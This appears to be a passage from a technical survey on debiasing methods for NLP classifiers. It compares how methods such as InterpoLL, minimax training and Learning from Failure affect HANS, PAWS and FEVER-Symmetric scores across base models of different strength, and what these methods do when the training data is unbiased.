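1. Train TinyBERT on the task. The training examples it gets wrong are the minority examples, and the rest are the majority examples.
2. For each majority example xᵢ, pick a random minority example xⱼ with the same label, and draw a random number λ between 0 and 0.5.
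3. Mix the base model's final-layer vectors for the two examples, z = (1 − λ) · f(xᵢ) + λ · f(xⱼ), and train on z with the label they share.

Suppose the two sentences in an entailed MNLI pair share most of their words. Step 3 mixes this pair's vector with the vector of an entailed pair that TinyBERT got wrong, probably because its sentences share few words. The mixture is still an example of entailment but carries less of the overlap cue, so the cue predicts the label less well. Because λ stays below 0.5, the majority example always makes up more than half of the mixture. Step 3 doesn't change the vectors of minority examples.

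The table includes two types of model not yet discussed. T5 reads a text with one network and writes its answer with another, and GPT-2 reads text only from left to right. All nine models were fine-tuned, not prompted.

| Base model | Parameters | HANS (%) | FEVER-Symmetric (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 62.4 → 75.6 (+13.2) | 55.9 → 68.7 (+12.8) | 33.8 → 56.9 (+23.1) |
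| GPT2-medium | 350 million | 61.2 → 67.8 (+6.6) | 64.7 → 69.2 (+4.5) | 44.9 → 54.3 (+9.4) |
| GPT2-large | 750 million | 70.8 → 77.4 (+6.6) | 66.8 → 72.1 (+5.3) | 47.5 → 59.6 (+12.1) |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 73.8 → 78.2 (+4.4) | 65.2 → 69.1 (+3.9) | 42.9 → 59.4 (+16.5) |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 74.7 → 80.1 (+5.4) | 68.1 → 74.5 (+6.4) | 45.4 → 60.5 (+15.1) |
| XLNet-large | 340 million | 75.3 → 81.6 (+6.3) | 69.4 → 78.2 (+8.8) | 47.6 → 59.7 (+12.1) |
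| ELECTRA-large | 340 million | 76.2 → 81.8 (+5.6) | 70.5 → 78.4 (+7.9) | 49.3 → 61.6 (+12.3) |
| T5-large | 770 million | 77.8 → 82.9 (+5.1) | 71.8 → 78.9 (+7.1) | 50.1 → 63.9 (+13.8) |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 78.9 → 84.5 (+5.6) | 72.4 → 79.7 (+7.3) | 51.2 → 65.1 (+13.9) |

The main contrast is between BERT-base, which gains 13.2 points on HANS from debiasing, and the other eight models, which gain 5.7 on average. Gains don't decline steadily as base models get stronger. T5-3B has the highest ordinary score but gains more than BERT-large. GPT2-medium starts slightly below BERT-base but gains half as much, so a weak baseline alone doesn't predict a large gain.

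Part of that contrast may come from the ordinary BERT-base score. Bhargava and colleagues got ordinary BERT-base to 69% on HANS with their own training program. InterpoLL's 75.6% would be a gain of 6.6 points over that score, the same gain as for the two GPT-2 models.

The larger models have the same problem. Bhargava and colleagues' ordinary BERT-large scored 72.0% with the standard library's program and 77.8% with their own, and their ordinary RoBERTa-large scored 80.0% and 82.1%. Debiased RoBERTa-large reached 80.1% with InterpoLL and 79.1% with minimax training, both below the better ordinary score. These scores come from different research groups with different training code, so debiasing might still improve a well-trained RoBERTa-large, but a gain of four or five points over a weaker ordinary model doesn't show that it would.

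### Gains that do not shrink

Stronger base models do not always gain less from debiasing. Minimax training improves XLNet-large slightly more than BERT-base on FEVER-Symmetric, even though XLNet-large scores 13.4 points higher after ordinary training. On PAWS, all four models gain between 17.7 and 19.2 points, but this is weaker evidence because two of the three large models start with little advantage over BERT-base. A model's advantage can vary between challenge sets. After ordinary training, RoBERTa-large beats BERT-base by 12.3 points on HANS but by only 2.8 on PAWS.

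Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues provide a better test on PAWS, because their ordinary XLNet-large starts well ahead of BERT-base. They gave four base models their second round of fine-tuning, on minority examples chosen with a bag-of-words model:

| Base model | PAWS (%) | FEVER-Symmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.5 → 48.8 (+14.3) | 57.7 → 61.0 (+3.3) |
| BERT-large | 36.0 → 54.4 (+18.4) | 59.7 → 67.8 (+8.1) |
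| XLNet-base | 37.1 → 55.2 (+18.1) | 63.9 → 67.8 (+3.9) |
| XLNet-large | 48.4 → 65.2 (+16.8) | 68.8 → 75.3 (+6.5) |

On HANS, debiasing raised XLNet-large's accuracy by 7.0 points, from 76.1% to 83.1%, and BERT-base's by 7.6 points. The larger models didn't lose much more in-distribution accuracy, which fell on QQP by 1.9 points for BERT-base, 2.9 for BERT-large and 1.4 for XLNet-large.

The PAWS differences are too small to show that stronger models gain more. The test has only 677 pairs, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.9 points from the choice of pairs alone. BERT-base's score after the second round also had a standard deviation of 5.2 points across seeds. The results are still evidence against a large drop in the gain for stronger models, such as the one minimax training shows on HANS.

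InterpoLL's gains on PAWS drop from 23.1 points for BERT-base to between 9.4 and 16.5 points for the other models. In its experiments, BERT-large without debiasing scores 42.9% on PAWS, compared with 38.6% in the minimax experiments and 36.0% in those of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues. The larger models in the InterpoLL comparison therefore started from a higher baseline, which may explain some of the disagreement between the three papers.

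Strong models can also keep gaining when the test data come from a new domain. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, fine-tuned models on SNLI, an inference dataset with one genre of text, and tested them on MNLI, which has many. They had GPT-3 write 47,955 unlabelled sentence pairs in the style of some MNLI genres. Several fine-tuned copies of the base model then predicted label probabilities for each pair, and another copy learned to match the average of those predictions.

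Over ten seeds, the method raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 75.0% to 76.5% and the stronger DeBERTa's from 84.6% to 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from learning from several models at once, and the generated pairs added about half a point for each base model. The two gained almost equally despite starting nearly ten points apart. But the method prepares a model for new kinds of text and doesn't target a known bias, so these results provide little evidence about whether strong models still rely on shortcuts.

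### Interventions that help one model and hurt another

If a strong base model has already overcome a bias, a debiasing method might help a weak model but not the strong one. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) reports a result close to this. The method replaces the model's single classifier with ten, called experts, and adds a router that sets how much weight each expert gets on each input. During training, a penalty pushes the router to send different inputs to different experts, which is meant to make them rely on different features.

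The router learns which experts work on the training data, and this can mislead it when a shortcut stops working. At test time, Honda and colleagues therefore replaced its weights in one of two ways. Uniform weighting averages the experts' probabilities. Argmin weighting finds the lowest probability that any expert gives to each label, and then picks the label for which this lowest probability is highest. A label on which one expert puts almost no probability is unlikely to win. The table shows mean HANS accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation:

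| Weights at test time | BERT-base (%) | DeBERTa-v3-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the router | 59.4 ± 5.5 | 66.3 ± 1.8 |
| Uniform | 63.6 ± 5.7 | 60.8 ± 10.3 |
| Argmin | 67.2 ± 4.6 | 74.4 ± 8.4 |

Uniform weighting raised BERT-base's score by 4.2 points and lowered DeBERTa's by 5.5. Both changes are uncertain because the mean of 60.8% has a standard error of 4.6 points. Argmin weighting, applied to the same trained models, raised both scores by about eight points. The experiment did not include a DeBERTa model with ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the whole method gains over ordinary training. The results show that one variant can fail on a larger model while another works, but they don't show that the larger model had nothing left to gain.

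DeBERTa also shows that accuracy on the training task is a poor guide to accuracy on a challenge set. It scored 91.8% on MNLI, compared with about 90% for Bhargava and colleagues' ordinary RoBERTa-large. On HANS, however, it scored 66.3% with the router's weights, while RoBERTa-large scored 80% or more. The two models had different classifiers and training code, so the gap may not come from the base models.

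Harm can be hard to see on a weak model. Bhargava and colleagues tried adapters, small trainable layers inside a network whose original weights stay fixed, because they hoped that this would preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Adapters lowered HANS accuracy for all four base models:

| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Adapters (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 54.0 | 51.0 | −3.0 |
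| BERT-large | 72.0 | 57.2 | −14.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 73.1 | 57.2 | −15.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.0 | 75.9 | −4.0 |

BERT-base was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so its score had almost no room to fall. A researcher who tested only BERT-base would have found adapters nearly harmless. The adapter scores come from single runs, but differences of 15 points are probably too large to be due to chance.

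The same paper describes an intervention that worked only on the stronger model. Bhargava and colleagues tracked a model's confidence in the correct label of each MNLI example during training, then trained on the examples where confidence stayed low. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS with about a quarter of the training data, but lost its HANS performance when they added more. They found no such subset for BERT-base, even though they selected examples using BERT-base's own confidence.

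### Why gains might shrink

The simplest explanation is that a strong model has less room to improve. Without debiasing, BERT-base gets 37.4% of HANS wrong in the minimax experiments, and XLNet-large gets 23.9% wrong. Debiasing improved BERT-base by 10.2 points. If it removed the same share of errors from XLNet-large, that model would gain 10.2 × 23.9 / 37.4, or about 6.5 points. It gained 2.5, so having less room to improve accounts for roughly half of the decline. It can't explain the result for GPT2-medium, which had slightly more room to improve than BERT-base in the InterpoLL experiments but gained half as much.

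A second explanation is that strong models have already learned the minority examples. Tu and colleagues argue in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) that pretrained models do better on challenge sets because they generalize better from the few minority examples in their training data. According to Bhargava and colleagues' summary of the work, longer fine-tuning improves HANS scores only if the training data include such examples. A debiasing method that directs a model's attention to these examples would then improve a model less if it already uses them well.

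Stronger models have fewer forgettable examples, which fits this explanation. An example is forgettable if the model never learned it, or learned it and then forgot it. In MNLI, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found 63,390 forgettable examples for the bag-of-words model, 46,740 for a small recurrent network and 17,748 for BERT-base.

However, a model that has already learned an example can still improve. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked at the probability of entailment that BERT-base gives to HANS pairs. Before the second round, only a cutoff far above the usual 0.5 could separate entailed from non-entailed pairs. The model gave nearly all pairs of both kinds a probability above 0.5, so it labelled them as entailment. After the second round, 0.5 was the best cutoff. Some of the improvement therefore came from better use of information that the model already had, and a strong model might improve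 in the same way.

Another possibility is that the auxiliary model's mistakes stop matching the main model's. A bag-of-words model may fail on many examples that XLNet-large finds easy, and extra training on those would be wasted. Korakakis and Vlachos cite work by Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), who found that common auxiliary models often give low weight to examples that are useful for training the main model. But two results count against a mismatch as the general cause:

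- Minimax training sets its weights by the main model's own losses, which should limit the mismatch, and its HANS gains shrink the most.
- The second round uses a fixed set of examples chosen by a bag-of-words model, and XLNet-large gained nearly as much from it on HANS as BERT-base did.

A close match between the auxiliary and main models may not even be desirable. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used BERT-base's own forgettable examples for its second round of training, it scored 68.9% on HANS, compared with 70.5% when they used the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples. The bag-of-words set was larger, but a sample of it cut to the same size as BERT-base's set still worked better. Korakakis and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with auxiliary models up to the size of BERT-large, and BERT-base's HANS score stayed between 74.8% and 75.6%. They ran this check only with BERT-base as the main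 model, so it doesn't show whether a large main model needs a different auxiliary.

The last explanation is that researchers chose the settings on BERT-base, and these may suit larger models less well. For minimax training, Korakakis and Vlachos found that two or three passes of ordinary fine-tuning before the weighting starts work best, and that HANS scores fall if this phase is shorter or longer. Larger models may learn the shortcut and its exceptions at a different speed. InterpoLL similarly depends on the range of λ, and drawing λ from other distributions lowered accuracy sharply.

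Honda and colleagues repeated the search for their own method's settings on DeBERTa and found the same values as for BERT-base, so poor tuning is a less likely reason for the failure of uniform weighting. However, they searched only a few values and chose between them using only in-distribution data.

They also reran several earlier methods on BERT-base without using challenge sets to choose the settings, and the results show how much published gains can depend on tuning even when the base model stays the same. Utama and colleagues' method for unknown biases, combined with confidence regularization, raised HANS accuracy from 55.2% to 63.7% but lowered PAWS accuracy from 36.7% to 31.0%. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, reached 57.3% on HANS, about two points above ordinary training, but that difference is within the noise. If these methods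 need a challenge set to find good settings for BERT-base, they will probably need one for each new base model.

No published experiment described here separates the four explanations. Limited room for improvement certainly plays a part on HANS. Researchers could most easily rule out tuning, by searching equally hard for good settings on every base model.

### Points gained and errors removed

Whether a strong model gains less can also depend on the unit. A gain in points treats a rise from 60% to 65% the same as one from 90% to 95%, although the second halves the number of errors. The alternative is the share of errors that the method removes:

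share of errors removed = (debiased score − ordinary score) / (100 − ordinary score)

For the second round on HANS, this is 7.6 / 37.1, or 20%, for BERT-base and 7.0 / 23.9, or 29%, for XLNet-large. The stronger model gained slightly fewer points but lost a larger share of its errors. The table compares the three methods that researchers tested on both models:

| Method | BERT-base on HANS (%) | Errors removed | XLNet-large on HANS (%) | Errors removed |
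|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round on minority examples | 62.9 → 70.5 | 20% | 76.1 → 83.1 | 29% |
| Minimax training | 62.6 → 72.8 | 27% | 76.1 → 78.6 | 10% |
| InterpoLL | 62.4 → 75.6 | 35% | 75.3 → 81.6 | 26% |

Changing the unit reverses the result for the second round but not for the other two. For minimax training, the decline on HANS holds in either unit. Among the eight larger models in the InterpoLL experiments, the gains in points are nearly flat, but the share removed tends to rise with the ordinary score, from 17% for GPT2-medium to 27% for T5-3B. BERT-base is again the exception.

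Points measure how many more answers out of a hundred will be correct on data like the challenge set. The share of errors removed measures how much of the remaining problem the method solves, and it is fairer when the ordinary scores are far apart. This share is a net figure, because debiasing can also introduce new errors, such as on entailed pairs that the ordinary model got right.

In the table, the best method on BERT-base is not the best on XLNet-large, which is another, more practical reason to test several base models. The second round comes last on BERT-base and first on XLNet-large, although the ordinary scores in the three papers are within about a point of each other. On PAWS, the order of the debiased scores reverses. InterpoLL leads on BERT-base with 56.9%, followed by minimax training with 53.7% and the second round with 48.8%. On XLNet-large, the second round leads with 65.2%,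 followed by minimax training with 62.9% and InterpoLL with 59.7%.

This comparison combines results from three papers, and scores vary between runs. The best of the three XLNet-large runs with the second round reached 86.8% on HANS, against an average of 83.1%, so their standard deviation was at least 3.2 points. The second round's lead of 1.5 points over InterpoLL could easily be chance, but its lead of 4.5 points over minimax training is more convincing. A researcher who used BERT-base scores to rank the three methods for XLNet-large would still have put them in the wrong order.

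### Effective robustness

Stronger models raise a further problem. A change that simply makes a model better at the task will usually raise its out-of-distribution score as well, without making the model any less dependent on the particular dataset. Effective robustness takes out the part of the score that in-distribution accuracy already predicts:

effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − T(in-distribution accuracy)

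T is a trend fitted to many ordinarily fine-tuned models. It gives the out-of-distribution accuracy to expect from a model with a given in-distribution accuracy. The relation is usually closer to a straight line after converting each accuracy p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), so researchers fit

logit T(p) = a + b · logit(p)

Suppose, for example, that b = 1 and a = −log 3. The odds of a right answer out-of-distribution are then a third of the odds in-distribution. An ordinary model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so the trend predicts odds of 3 to 1 out-of-distribution, or 75% accuracy.

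| Model | In-distribution (%) | Out-of-distribution (%) | Trend predicts (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, ordinary | 84 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 0 |
| Weaker model, method A | 86 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 0 |
| Weaker model, method B | 83 | 70.0 | 61.9 | 8.1 |
| Stronger model, ordinary | 90 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0 |

Method A gains 3.6 points out of distribution, but any ordinary model with 86% in-distribution accuracy would score as well there. Method B gains 6.4 points out of distribution while losing a point in distribution, so its effective robustness is larger than its gain. The stronger ordinary model has the highest out-of-distribution score in the table but no effective robustness.

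Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied this measure to more than 350 models. Their in-distribution dataset was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles. They also tested the models on 15 other question-answering datasets, including ones about news, product reviews and medical articles. They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer.

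Fully fine-tuned models followed a single trend between SQuAD score and performance on the other datasets. A stronger base model did better on those datasets by about as much as its SQuAD score predicted. Effective robustness, which is performance beyond that prediction, was about the same across architectures and was not strongly related to size among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models. Models that answered from a prompt, without fine-tuning, did better on the other datasets than the trend predicted.

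Awadalla and colleagues also tested RXF and FreeLB, two methods that aim to improve robustness by training a model to cope with small disturbances to its input. Earlier work had compared these methods with only a few models and hadn't tested them widely on question answering. With hundreds of models for comparison, Awadalla and colleagues found that the two methods gave no noticeable improvement beyond the trend for models trained without them.

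This result is a reason to be careful about how gains are measured, but it doesn't show that debiasing fails. RXF and FreeLB don't target a dataset bias, and the 15 datasets reflect natural differences in source and aren't challenge sets built to make a shortcut fail. Most of the models were also fine-tuned only once, although robustness differed little on average when Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with different seeds.

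A reliable trend is harder to find on challenge sets. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, MNLI accuracy rose from 67% for the smallest BERT to 80% for BERT-medium, while HANS accuracy stayed between 50% and 52%. BERT-base then reached 84% on MNLI and 69% on HANS, so a single straight line doesn't fit all these models. Among the four ordinary models that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested on PAWS, XLNet-large has the lowest QQP score, at 89.2%, but by far the highest PAWS score, which is the opposite of the expected trend. Researchers would need to test many more ordinary models before they could subtract a meaningful prediction from a debiased model's score on either test.

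Effective robustness also depends on the out-of-distribution data being free of the bias. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik et al., 2023) measured how much question-answering models rely on seven specific shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. Debiasing often reduced this reliance but lowered scores on other datasets, and in some cases a model that relied more on a shortcut scored much higher on those datasets. Models trained on different question-answering datasets also relied on the same shortcuts to a similar degree. A debiased model can therefore fall on or below the trend because the shortcut it now uses less would have raised its scores on the other datasets.

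## What do debiasing methods do when the training data is not biased?

Most of the experiments described so far used training data that researchers already knew to be biased. People with a new dataset usually don't know whether it is biased. Finding out takes work, such as training a hypothesis-only classifier or building a challenge set, and many users would rather apply a debiasing method as a precaution. That makes sense only if the method does little harm when the data is unbiased.

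How much debiasing reduces accuracy on unbiased data depends mainly on the auxiliary model. If that model can learn any pattern in the training data, the loss can be large. If it is given only one known cue, such as word overlap, the loss is usually small. "Unbiased" here means only that a particular feature doesn't predict the label, so the data may still contain other biases.

### When the auxiliary model learns the task

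Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, introduced a method known as LfF, which trains an auxiliary model and a main model side by side. The auxiliary model can use the whole input. Its loss favours examples that it already finds easy:

auxiliary loss = (1 − a(y)^q) / q

Here a(y) is again its probability for the right label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is a(y)^q times the ordinary gradient. With q = 1, an example at 0.9 keeps nine tenths of its ordinary gradient and one at 0.1 keeps a tenth, so training strengthens whatever the auxiliary model learned first. The main model trains on the ordinary loss, multiplied by a weight for each example:

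W = CE_aux / (CE_main + CE_aux)

CE_aux and CE_main are the ordinary losses, −log a(y) and −log m(y), of the two models on that example. Some typical values show what the weight does:

| Example | Auxiliary loss | Main loss | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Bias-neutral, already learned by the auxiliary model | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Bias-conflicting | 3 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

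In heavily biased data, nearly all the examples that the method gives low weights are bias-aligned, as intended. When the data has no shortcut, the easiest thing to learn is the task itself. The auxiliary model then gets bias-neutral examples right by learning the task, but the method gives them the same low weight as if they contained a shortcut.

The damage comes from weighting examples unequally, since lowering all the weights equally would only slow training down. Suppose the auxiliary model has learned 95 of 100 unbiased examples and fails on the other five, with the losses in the table. Those five carry 4.3 of a total weight of 12.9, or a third. When there is no bias, the examples a model fails on are likely to be unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, so a third of the training signal would come from five poor examples.

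Nam and colleagues designed the method for data in which the biased feature almost determines the label, and tested it on training sets in which 95% to 99.5% of the examples were bias-aligned. They also found that even a strong correlation can be harmless. In their Colored MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, each digit usually has its own color. When 99% of the training images followed this pattern, a network trained to recognize digits got 50.3% right on test images without the pattern, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. A network trained to recognize color got almost 100% with either training set, because color is easier to learn than shape. A debiasing method therefore has nothing to fix when the task is to recognize color, even though the dataset is just as skewed.

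### When the auxiliary model sees only one cue

An auxiliary model limited to word-overlap features can't learn the task from unbiased data. If overlap doesn't predict the label and the three labels are equally common, the best it can do is give each label a probability of 1/3 on every example. The formulas from the first section then give:

- Under reweighting, every example gets the weight 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. All relative weights stay equal, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
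- Under the product of experts, the loss is the ordinary one.
- Confidence regularization raises all the teacher's probabilities to the power 2/3. A target of 0.95 drops to 0.85 if the other two labels share the rest equally, so the main model learns to be less confident, but the right label stays on top.

This protection depends on the cue carrying no information about the label. A hypothesis-only model can use more than one cue, and some of what it learns may be relevant to the task. A large enough auxiliary model can also memorize training examples, and its predictions will then be confident on unbiased data too. A model built for one bias is safer but, as described earlier, may do nothing about the others.

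### How strong and how common a bias is

Few real datasets are either free of bias or 99% bias-aligned. To describe what lies between, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, separate the magnitude of a bias from its prevalence. The magnitude of a feature a is the distance between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples with that feature:

magnitude(a) = Σ_y P(y) · log [P(y) / P(y | a)]

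It is zero if the feature leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Suppose that ten labels are equally common and that a feature raises the probability of one of them from 10% to 50%, with the other nine sharing the rest. The magnitude is then 0.37. If the feature raises it to 98%, the magnitude is 3.2. Prevalence is the share of examples that contain any feature whose magnitude exceeds a threshold θ:

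prevalence = Σ P(a), over all features a with magnitude(a) > θ

Every example in the usual image benchmarks for debiasing has a biased feature, so the prevalence is 1. Kuang and colleagues found a much lower prevalence in two datasets collected for other purposes. At a threshold of 0.1, it was 0.08 for the link between gender and skateboards in the photo collection COCO, and 0.15 for the link between race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants.

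They also explain why strong biases tend to be rare. Take a feature that is either present or absent, and a task with two labels. If a share p of the examples has the feature, and its presence raises the probability of one label by d, then its absence raises the probability of the other label by only

d · p / (1 − p)

Suppose that 5% of hypotheses contain the word "never" and that the word raises the probability of contradiction by 50 points. Its absence then lowers that probability by only 2.6 points, so the other 95% of examples are nearly free of this bias. Most words are rare, so biases from single words will usually have low prevalence.

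The strict form of word-overlap bias that HANS tests is also strong but rare in MNLI. By McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's counts, 89% of the training pairs with complete overlap are labeled entailment, which gives a magnitude of about 0.9 if the other two labels are merged, but these pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set. Partial overlap is a weaker and much more common cue, so overlap bias as a whole is more prevalent.

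### Accuracy lost on images

Kuang and colleagues built versions of Colored MNIST with different magnitudes and prevalences and trained several methods on each. DisEnt, like LfF, has an auxiliary model that sees the whole input, but it also creates new training examples by swapping the biased features of existing ones. The table shows average accuracy on a test set in which color doesn't predict the digit:

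| Training data | Colors linked to a digit | Images of a linked color that show its digit | Ordinary training (%) | LfF (%) | DisEnt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 of 10 | – | 94.1 | 70.2 | 75.2 |
| Weak bias | 10 of 10 | 50% | 91.7 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Strong but rare bias | 1 of 10 | 98% | 89.8 | 63.3 | 72.2 |
| Strong and common bias | 10 of 10 | 98% | 53.4 | 64.6 | 67.4 |

When the training data has strong and common bias, as in the usual benchmark, LfF gains 11 points and DisEnt gains 14. On unbiased data, LfF loses 24 points and DisEnt loses 19. A researcher who ran only the usual benchmark would recommend both methods, but a user with unbiased data would be much better off without them.

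The two middle rows matter more in practice because they show that some bias in the data isn't enough to make debiasing worthwhile. With one strongly biased color, LfF had an accuracy of 58.0% on images in which that color appears with the wrong digit, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training, even though these are the images LfF should help with. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights in this experiment and found that LfF gave bias-neutral images low weights, as the mechanism above predicts.

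The name "low magnitude low prevalence" for the weak-bias condition is debatable. Each of the ten colors has a magnitude of 0.37, so a threshold of 0.1 would put the condition's prevalence at 1. The finding that debiasing hurts in this condition doesn't depend on the name.

The pattern was similar on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of photos of ten kinds of object in which the biased feature is the type of distortion, such as blur. LfF gained 3.6 points when the bias was strong and common. But when the training photos were unbiased, LfF scored 52.0% and DisEnt 58.5%, compared with 67.9% for ordinary training.

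In Nam and colleagues' own earlier experiments, LfF also helped less on Colored MNIST when the training data was less biased. Its gain over ordinary training fell from 28.1 points with 99.5% bias-aligned images to 7.8 points with 95%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, however, the gain stayed between 14 and 19 points over the same range, with no clear trend.

These are all image tasks, and there are two reasons the losses might be smaller for language models. The networks started from random weights, so they had to learn everything from the reweighted examples, while a fine-tuned language model has already learned a lot in pretraining. Kuang and colleagues also used each method's published settings, which its developers chose for heavily biased data. Other settings might do less harm, but a user who doesn't know how biased the data are can't easily choose better ones.

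Debiasing doesn't have to reduce accuracy on unbiased images. In *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024) first sort the training images by whether an ordinary network ever learns to classify them. They then train a classifier on blends of an easy image and a hard one, with the labels blended in the same proportion, while another small network learns which proportions are hardest for the classifier. On CIFAR-10 with no added distortion, the method reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for ordinary training.

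This method mixes easy examples into training instead of suppressing them, which may be why it does no harm. Blending images is also a common way to improve a classifier, whether or not the data are biased. A version with fixed blending proportions already reached 93.7%, so the gain over plain training may have little to do with debiasing.

### A repair, and what happened on text

To address this, Kuang and colleagues damage the auxiliary model's input so that the model can't learn the task. For images, they cut each picture into patches and shuffle them, which destroys shapes but keeps colors. For text, they shuffle the words. The main model still trains on the intact input, and the rest of the debiasing method stays the same.

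| Unbiased training data | Method | Without repair (%) | With repair (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | LfF | 70.2 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 96% |
| Colored MNIST | DisEnt | 75.2 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 90% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | LfF | 52.0 | 57.3 | 67.9 | 33% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | DisEnt | 58.5 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 65% |

The repair works almost completely for digits, which differ only in shape. Photos of objects also have textures and colors that survive the shuffling, so the auxiliary model can still learn part of the task. The result also depends on patch size. For LfF on photos with strong but rare bias, one patch size raised accuracy from 54.2% to 63.1%, while the three others left it between 53.7% and 55.4%. Even after the repair, ordinary training was still better on unbiased data in every case.

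For text, Kuang and colleagues tested the repair with BERT and Just Train Twice on two real datasets, MNLI and CivilComments. In MNLI, the biased feature is negation words in the hypothesis. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are correlated with the toxic label. They report average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, where a group is a combination of a label and a biased feature.

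| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training (%) | Just Train Twice (%) | Just Train Twice with repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Average | 80.1 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| MNLI | Worst group | 76.4 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| CivilComments | Average | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 50.9 | 59.5 | 65.9 |

Performance on text did not collapse as it did on images. Average accuracy barely changed, and on CivilComments the method worked as intended. On MNLI, however, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points, and even with the repair, worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than after ordinary training. Both datasets consist of naturally collected text with known biases, so these results don't show what debiasing does on unbiased text.

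Shuffling words also works less well than shuffling the parts of a digit, because an auxiliary model trained on shuffled sentences can still learn some of the task, as the bag-of-words model from He and colleagues can. The method will therefore still give too little weight to some good examples.

### Question answering with strong and weak biases

For language, a better comparison of more and less biased training data comes from Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*. Their task is to find the answer to a question in a given text. They trained four auxiliary models:

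- one that sees only the question word, such as "when" or "who";
- one that sees only the sentence most similar to the question;
- one that sees the text without the question;
- a small network that sees everything but can learn only simple patterns.

Three of the four auxiliary models have a restricted input, so most of the method relies on known cues. The method also limits how much it down-weights examples. Each cue gets a factor of 1 − (auxiliary model's score / ordinary model's score) on the training dataset. If the auxiliary model answers 30% of the questions correctly and the ordinary model answers 60%, the factor is 0.5. For each example, the method multiplies this factor by the auxiliary model's probability for the right answer, or by zero if the auxiliary model gets the example wrong. It then uses the lowest of the four products as the bias weight, so an example loses influence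 only if all four auxiliary models get it right.

Wu and colleagues put this bias weight into both reweighting and confidence regularization. They trained BERT-base on one dataset at a time and tested it on six others. The changes in the table are in the percentage of answers that match the correct one exactly:

| Training data | Examples solved by all four auxiliary models | Out-of-domain change, reweighting | Out-of-domain change, confidence regularization |
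|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.2% | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| TriviaQA | 6.2% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| NewsQA | 1.0% | +0.5 | −0.1 |

The gain shrinks as the bias becomes less common and is close to zero on NewsQA, where in-domain accuracy changed by −0.3 and +0.1 points. The method has so little effect there because it leaves the weights of 99% of the examples unchanged. A debiasing method used as a precaution should have little effect when there is little bias, but NewsQA isn't unbiased, since at least one auxiliary model solves 31.8% of its examples.

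Three datasets are few, and they also differ in size and kind of text. The method also trains the main model on the probabilities of an ordinarily trained teacher instead of on the plain labels. When Wu and colleagues removed the teacher from the reweighting version, its out-of-domain score after training on Natural Questions fell by 1.95 points, slightly more than the whole gain, so reweighting by itself seems to have contributed little. All of these runs used BERT-base, so it is unknown whether a stronger base model would gain more or less.

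Restricting the auxiliary model to one cue doesn't prevent debiasing from lowering accuracy when that cue works on much of the data. Wu and colleagues also tried plain confidence regularization with only the most-similar-sentence model, which solves 51% of the examples in Natural Questions. In-domain accuracy fell by 5.3 points, and out-of-domain accuracy rose by only 0.3. The method had lowered the main model's confidence on about half of its training examples, many of which were evidently useful.

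### Useful examples in biased datasets

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, looked for such useful examples in MNLI and FEVER. Debiasing methods assume that if an auxiliary model solves an example by a shortcut, the main model will use the same shortcut. To check this, they compared an ordinary BERT-base with two auxiliary models, TinyBERT and a BERT that saw only the hypothesis or claim:

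1. Take the validation examples that both the main model and the auxiliary model get right.
2. Remove one word or word piece at a time and record how much each model's score for the right label changes. This gives a list of numbers for each model, which shows what its answer depends on.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two lists. A low value means that the models used different parts of the input.
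4. Set the cutoff for "different" by the judgments of two people, who together looked at 1,000 examples.

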